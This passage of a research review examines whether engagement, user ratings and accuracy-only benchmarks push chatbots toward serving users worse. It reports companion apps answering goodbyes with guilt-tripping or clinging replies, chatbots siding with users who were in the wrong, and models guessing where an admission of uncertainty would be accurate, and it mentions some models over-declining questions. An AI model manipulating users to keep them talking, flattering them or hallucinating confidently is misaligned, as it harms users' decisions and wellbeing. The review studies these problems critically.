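The chatbot normally wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers didn't train the chatbot itself on these scores, so any change in users' behaviour came from this selection step. Across the company's A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

A 30-day test on new users compared reward models trained to predict whether the conversation would continue, whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to ask for a different one, or both.

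| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. The version that avoided replies users rejected barely lengthened conversations but produced about twice the gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The advantage of all three versions grew over the month, so novelty probably doesn't explain that advantage.

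Irvine and colleagues found good evidence that selecting replies for engagement increases engagement, and that the choice of metric matters, but little evidence about whether users benefit. They treated engagement as the purpose of a chatbot built for entertainment, and measured conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and return rates. They did not measure loneliness, sleep or whether users were glad of the time they had spent. A rise in retention could have come from better writing, flattery or a stronger attachment to a character.

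### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test because the user has said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

They then examined six popular companion apps. On each app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss. Some companions described physically holding the user back.

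PolyBuzz gave such replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The other five apps averaged 37.4%.

In an experiment testing whether these replies work, 1,178 adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, then said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. On average, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages after a neutral reply. When the companion answered that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

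An engagement metric would have counted all of the extra messages as a success, but they did not reflect extra enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment, hinting at something more to come made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than others did. In a sample of participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the software, and some were annoyed with it.

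The experiment may overstate how well the tactics work in ordinary life. A pop-up told participants when to say goodbye, so they were not leaving for dinner or bed. They also knew they were in a paid study.

A company may not be able to rely on cancellations to expose such tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after the companion grabbed the user by the arm. After the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, the tactic that had held people longest, the average was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. However, participants were reacting to a single message in an imaginary app, and repeated hints with nothing behind them might exhaust users' patience, as too many notifications do.

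The cause of this behaviour is unclear. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from optimisation of the model, instructions from the developer or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. They argue that its absence in Flourish shows the importance of a company's aims, but one app is weak evidence for that. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a clingy goodbye might come from a user's description of a jealous partner. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, which could be another source.

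Chai is the company with a published method for selecting replies that prolong conversations, yet among the five apps that used tactics to keep users from leaving, it had the lowest rate. This doesn't fit well with the idea that engagement training causes these tactics, but Chai may have changed its system between 2023 and the 2025 audit. Selecting for longer conversations also needn't produce such tactics, since a companion chatbot can hold someone's interest long before they try to leave.

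### Manipulation that users don't notice

In a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), De Freitas reported that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. This suggests that users may be able to protect themselves, but only if they recognise the manipulation.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied manipulative replies from general chatbots with 34 participants. They borrowed the idea of dark patterns, which are website designs that trick or pressure people, such as by hiding the option to cancel. They used earlier research and reports of real incidents to draw up categories of manipulative reply, including replies that prolong a conversation, distort what a user believes, steer a decision, extract private information or obscure where a claim came from.

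Participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios. They readily noticed false claims of authority, intrusive questions and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery and wordiness, which they took for normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group accepted or preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. People probably notice less manipulation in ordinary use, where they have no neutral reply for comparison.

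The study can't show how common these replies are or what produces them, because the researchers supplied the examples. Their definition covers manipulation whether the developer intended it or it emerged by accident, since an outsider often can't tell. However, Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training did cause related behaviour. Models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

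### How far the comparison with social media goes

Training a chatbot for engagement can change the content directly, because the chatbot writes for one person at a time. A feed can show only what other people have written, and much of the trouble after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 arose because publishers and political parties adapted their posts to it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a host who can bioengineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible, an analogy that fits a chatbot even better than a feed.

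Direct control over what a chatbot says also makes problems easier to fix. OpenAI could train GPT-5 to flatter less, whereas Facebook could not rewrite its publishers' posts. But outsiders have more trouble finding the problems, because most chatbot conversations are private, unlike the public tweets that Milli and colleagues studied.

People also tell a chatbot what they want, while the developers of a feed have to infer it from users' behaviour. When a companion chatbot ignores a goodbye, its developer can see this without six months of data and could mark down such replies the same day, much as OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's teasers after deciding they were a fault.

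The business models differ too. Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 from selling users' attention to advertisers, so more time on the site gave it more to sell. A chatbot company that charges a monthly fee doesn't have that incentive, but it needs subscribers to renew, and attachment can keep them paying as well as usefulness can. The companion apps show no simple link between business model and manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements at the time of the audit. Among the five apps that used manipulative goodbyes, these three had the two highest rates and the lowest. All five also sold premium features.

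Return visits can reflect a real benefit even on companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier research that talking to AI companions reduced loneliness. But some lonely people who return every evening might be putting off seeing friends.

Much chatbot use is for work, where engagement is probably a better guide to usefulness. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula has little impulse to keep chatting once they have it, so *p* in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is close to zero. If the formula fails, the user finds out quickly and may try a competitor. A high return rate is then reasonable evidence that the answers work, at least in ways the user can check before coming back.

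## Do people prefer the answers that serve them worse?

A person who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a sister may never learn how a different answer would have turned out, whereas someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it. Immediate ratings are therefore most likely to diverge from later outcomes when people ask for personal advice, which is what most of the research covers.

To show that people prefer answers that serve them worse, a study must measure both how people rate different answers and how those answers affect them later. Many studies measure only one of these, or ask people what they intend to do instead of checking what they did.

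### How often does AI take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the advice of 11 models with human judgements. Among answers that clearly took a position, they measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of them posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts that users described, such as lying or forging a signature.

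In its summary of these results, the paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans. This almost certainly means 49 percentage points, since the differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average about 49. For general advice, the models' rate was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would have made it only 58%. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated, because the posts were chosen for having a verdict against the writer, so the human rate was zero.

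The 87% leaves out most answers because they didn't clearly take a position. For a typical model, only 885 of its answers to the 3,027 general requests counted. The models also included GPT-4o, which came out before OpenAI tried to train flattery out of GPT-5.

AI advice can still be better than popular human advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants in total. Experts ranked AI answers above the top-voted advice on Reddit overall, and also for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. An expert's ranking is also an immediate judgement, but a better-informed one than a user's. People who prefer a flattering model may therefore be responding partly to real strengths.

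### Flattery, criticism and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved.

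After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Part of the reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

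Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot. A company training on either measure would favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

These are intentions that participants stated just after reading a reply or finishing a conversation. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised, returned to the chatbot or repaired the relationship. They also heard only one side of each conflict in the live conversations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

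The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them remorseful. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may explain a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is not the same as willingness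 to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then asked which they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Many participants apparently chose the sycophantic chatbot because they wanted to feel understood, not because they mistook flattery for good advice. A company that collects only a single rating can't tell whether it is rewarding a chatbot for making people feel understood or for giving advice they find useful.

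### What happened over several weeks

In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and more strongly intended to act on its advice. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

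Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people prefer a chatbot that serves them worse. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people they knew, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this comparison made real conversations less satisfying. But the effect was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, one of many outcomes in the study. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional well-being, on the time people spent with others or on how well they felt other people understood them. The main results don't show whether following its advice led to worse decisions.

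A chatbot can also win approval by being friendly, without agreeing with everything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the study, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot based on Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The friendliest versions expressed emotion and personal interest in the user, and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

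In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. They rated both about equally helpful throughout. A company relying on first impressions would have been right about which versions people preferred, but would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold.

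People grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they came to like them less. Those who used these versions scored 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points higher on interest in having an AI companion in future. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a possible sign of dependence, and estimate that it affected one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When people also discussed emotional topics, the estimate rose to one in 11. These figures come from trends in survey answers, not from evidence that anyone was unable to stop using the chatbot.

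After a month, users had become more attached to the friendlier versions than to colder ones, but these had made no measurable difference to their emotional health. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a substantial average effect is unlikely. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also too small to distinguish from zero.

The topic mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who discussed politics had better emotional health than this third group, and those who discussed emotional subjects had about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to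 improve emotional health rather than harming it, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study.

### Do people act on the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether people act on a chatbot's advice. Most of the 2,302 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The figure was above 60% even for the most consequential advice.

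People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had followed it. This gives some support to studies that measure only intentions. But both measures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how much of the advice they followed.

People do not always follow AI advice uncritically. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between the chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they looked at different kinds of sycophancy separately, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This result was exploratory, and the researchers had not deliberately varied flattery.

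People who discussed a personal problem had no lasting gain in well-being over those who discussed hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower immediately afterwards, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined scale, but two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened noticeably in about 6–8% of participants, and the rates were similar in every group.

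Anderson and colleagues cite this trial in support of their proposal for an optional chatbot mode that developers would optimise for long-term well-being. The trial is good evidence that people act on AI advice, but weak evidence that they are wrong to approve of it. The researchers did not compare popular answers with unpopular ones. Both groups talked to the same model, so the trial can't show whether the model's advice was better or worse than no advice. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, though it removed only 0.09% of messages. And three weeks may be too soon to see the benefit of a good decision about a job or a relationship.

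When GPT-4o had access to information about participants, they were more likely to follow its advice and had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than people who received less personal advice. An answer that appeals to someone because it fits their circumstances may also serve them better.

### What Claude's users liked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025, whereas the trials used tasks that researchers had designed. An AI classifier looked for conversations that might weaken a user's judgement. Claude might encourage a false belief, the user might let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or the user might hand over a personal decision, for example by asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

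The table gives the approximate frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Possible effect on the user | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a false belief | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over a moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over a personal decision | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are conversations where harm was possible, whether or not it happened. In a severe case of the first kind, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was spying on them. The classifier was also imprecise. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

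To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across all subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings that people might give to subjects such as relationships.

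Thumbs-up rates were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own judgement or values. Some people, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But when people adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, their ratings stayed above average. Most showed no sign of regret, even when their actions had cost them money or damaged a relationship.

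This is a plausible explanation of when ratings fail, since people can't mark an answer down for a mistake they haven't recognised. But the contrast is partly circular, because the classifier often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are bound to rate it poorly.

The study also can't show that weakening people's judgement caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and the researchers don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asked for a difficult message may have been pleased with how well it was written. People who press the thumbs buttons may also differ from other users. Users' approval of these answers may not fully carry over into training. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, an Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither clearly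 favoured nor discouraged them.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or models may have improved, leaving users fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

### Does heavy use cause harm?

People who use chatbots most tend to be worse off, but it is much harder to explain why. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence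 on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use might have made them lonelier, but people who were already becoming lonelier might also have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, not the amount of use, so the trial can't separate these explanations. Every condition involved a chatbot, so the trial also can't compare using one with not using one. It didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings.

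*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Measuring companionship before well-being makes it less likely that low well-being came first. But an event such as a divorce could still lead someone to rely on a companion chatbot, see fewer people and feel worse.

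Randomised trials have been more reassuring. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a companion chatbot. But the trial had only 183 participants, so it could have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but this too is a correlation.

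An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no such case. Trials also exclude or protect vulnerable people for good ethical reasons. The trial results therefore don't contradict reports of delusions among ChatGPT users. But they make it unlikely that a few minutes of daily use greatly changes most people's mental health within a month.

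### Users who notice flattery, and users who want it

Some people recognise flattery and stop trusting the chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Users described testing the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, comparing its answers with Claude's or Gemini's, and rephrasing questions to look for contradictions. Many found the constant praise irritating, and some tried to prevent it by asking the chatbot to adopt a different persona.

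For users like these, flattery should lower ratings. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, apparently because the combination seemed insincere. Cheng and colleagues found a milder effect, in which flattery still increased people's belief in a chatbot's integrity, but by less when the chatbot also had a warm, human-like style.

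Complaints about flattery on Reddit come only from people who notice it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Those who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it lower and trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. General scepticism about AI seems to offer little protection if people don't recognise that an answer is one-sided.

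Other Reddit users wanted affirmation. People who were isolated, or coping with trauma or mental illness, said it gave them emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it altogether could be a mistake. They may be right, especially about people who have nobody else to talk to. But like a thumbs-up, this evidence shows how users felt about the support, not whether they were better off months later.

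### How often does a high rating mislead?

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for serious cases. The moderate and severe categories add up to about 2% of conversations, ignoring any overlap. This overstates the problem in that many of these users came to no harm and some gave a thumbs-down. At the low end, the classifier found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. That is probably too low, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot what they did. The share of Claude conversations in which a high rating would seriously mislead Anthropic is therefore likely to be between one in 2,000 and one in 50. Other chatbots have different users and habits, so their rates could fall outside this range.

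The risk depends heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, the most common use of Claude. Ratings are probably least reliable when a user describes a dispute in which they were at fault. The models took the wrong side in about half of the Reddit posts, and the experiments suggest that people would have liked those answers.

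Milder flattery is much more common, but there is little evidence that it leaves people worse off. Over several weeks, its clearest harm was a drop of about a fifth of a point in satisfaction with other people, on a seven-point scale. Friendliness increased attachment without improving or damaging mental health. In most of these comparisons, people preferred a chatbot that served them about as well as the alternative, rather than one that served them worse. However, none of the trials lasted much longer than a month, and it can take years to find out whether leaving a job or a partner was a mistake.

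## Do benchmarks and leaderboards reward guessing and style?

Most benchmarks mark a model's answers against a key rather than by user approval, so flattery earns no points. But if a wrong answer is penalised no more than "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes says it doesn't know. On leaderboards that rank models by public votes, a pleasing style can win votes that accuracy alone would not.

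### How a test shapes a model that never trains on its questions

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model on different data, and both can correctly answer 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions without guessing. On the other 30, the first version responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets six right. The second scores 76 to the first's 70, so the developer keeps it and the training data that led it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scores shape development in this way throughout, including the choice of data, architectures and algorithms.

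Scores also have commercial value. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that AI companies seem to treat benchmarks as marketing that raises their valuations, which don't fall when academics question the results. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by that one leaderboard. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that language model development is increasingly organised around scores and rankings. These are observers' judgements, and companies rarely disclose how much a score counted in a particular release.

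### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to pretraining. An ordinary person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training material appear only once, the researchers expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the material contains no errors.

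Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual marking discourages this. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *L* points, an answer with a probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

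*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence, and the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks drawn from four leaderboards. Nine, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would apparently score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would score 5 or 6. The survey covers only the tests that attract the most attention. One of the four leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know" as correct.

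Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would give o4-mini a score of −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini a score of −5.

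OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always prevent a release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, presents a similar comparison as an improvement and says that "errors are worse than abstentions". The company could accept a slightly lower score on this test because it had another number to advertise.

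### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the marking rule to the questions in existing benchmarks, as some school examinations do. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time and a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they were inconsistent.

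The table shows each model's average score before and after the researchers added this check. Kalai and colleagues either stated the marking rule in the question or left it out.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
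| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. A company that cared only about accuracy would reject the check, even though it reduced false answers in all four models.

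The second column suggests that a penalty is enough to reverse the incentive, even if the model doesn't know about it. One argument for stating the penalty is fairness. Developers would disagree about the right hidden penalty, and a model that declines often and one that guesses often would each score best under different penalties. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best under all of them. The small gains in the third column don't come from declining to answer, because there the researchers replaced the check with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers.

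Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes OpenAI's argument, claiming that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models, which cannot detect when an answer lacks a basis in fact. If that is right, better benchmarks could teach a model to produce the words "I don't know", but not when to produce them.

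The SimpleQA results count against the stronger part of this claim. GPT-5-mini normally attempted 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When instructed to answer every question, it raised its accuracy over the whole set only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got fewer than one in ten of the previously declined questions right. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which required some usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

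Following a stated penalty is harder. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

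Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, on as many as 40% of the questions in the worst case. The models barely adjusted for the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct. They were apparently responding to the option to decline rather than to the stakes, so if a benchmark reports only how often a model declines, the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for good judgement.

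This may be a weakness of small models, since the leading models in the SimpleQA experiment did decline more often as the penalty rose. Training may also be able to teach the skill. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method, after an earlier one failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. When Moon trained a model on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose. It still failed a test that had been set in advance, mainly because it too often broke the rule it had been trained on.

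Too much caution is also a problem. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines at least tell the user where to find the answer.

### Who has changed the marking?

Some evaluators now penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that already give models a reason to abstain. It also recommends that researchers publish abstention rates alongside accuracy.

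The AA-Omniscience test matters more than most other specialist tests because it counts towards a widely used overall ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in November 2025. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), argues that most benchmarks reinforce overconfidence during training by rewarding guesses. VentureBeat reported that accuracy on the test and the hallucination rate then each made up 6.25% of the company's main ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%.

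The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Under the current weights, a model that gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest would raise its score by answering another question only if its chance of being right were above two-thirds. Under the earlier equal weights, it would have needed to be certain. The ranking still discourages wild guesses, but less than it did.

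The formula can lower a very strong model's score when it replaces "I don't know" replies with right answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. If it raised its accuracy to 80% by replacing some "I don't know" replies with right answers, its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the responses that weren't correct. Its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, which would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy. The simple net score would rise from 67 to 68.

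Results have improved a great deal since the test began. When it launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon took the lead with a net score of only 13. It had the highest accuracy, 54%, but also a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models now have a hallucination rate of 4% on the revised test, the lowest of any model.

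Developers can evidently make models much more willing to decline to answer. The public figures don't show whether the new marking led developers to do this, and customers' complaints about false answers could have had the same effect. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model.

Much of the ranking is also still based on tests marked right or wrong, including one of very hard academic questions that carries 10% of the weight. The harder part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal was to change the established benchmarks themselves, so that a specialist test wouldn't be outnumbered by tests that reward guessing.

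### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, only visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Arena fits a rating to each model so that differences between ratings match the votes as closely as possible. On the usual chess-style scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

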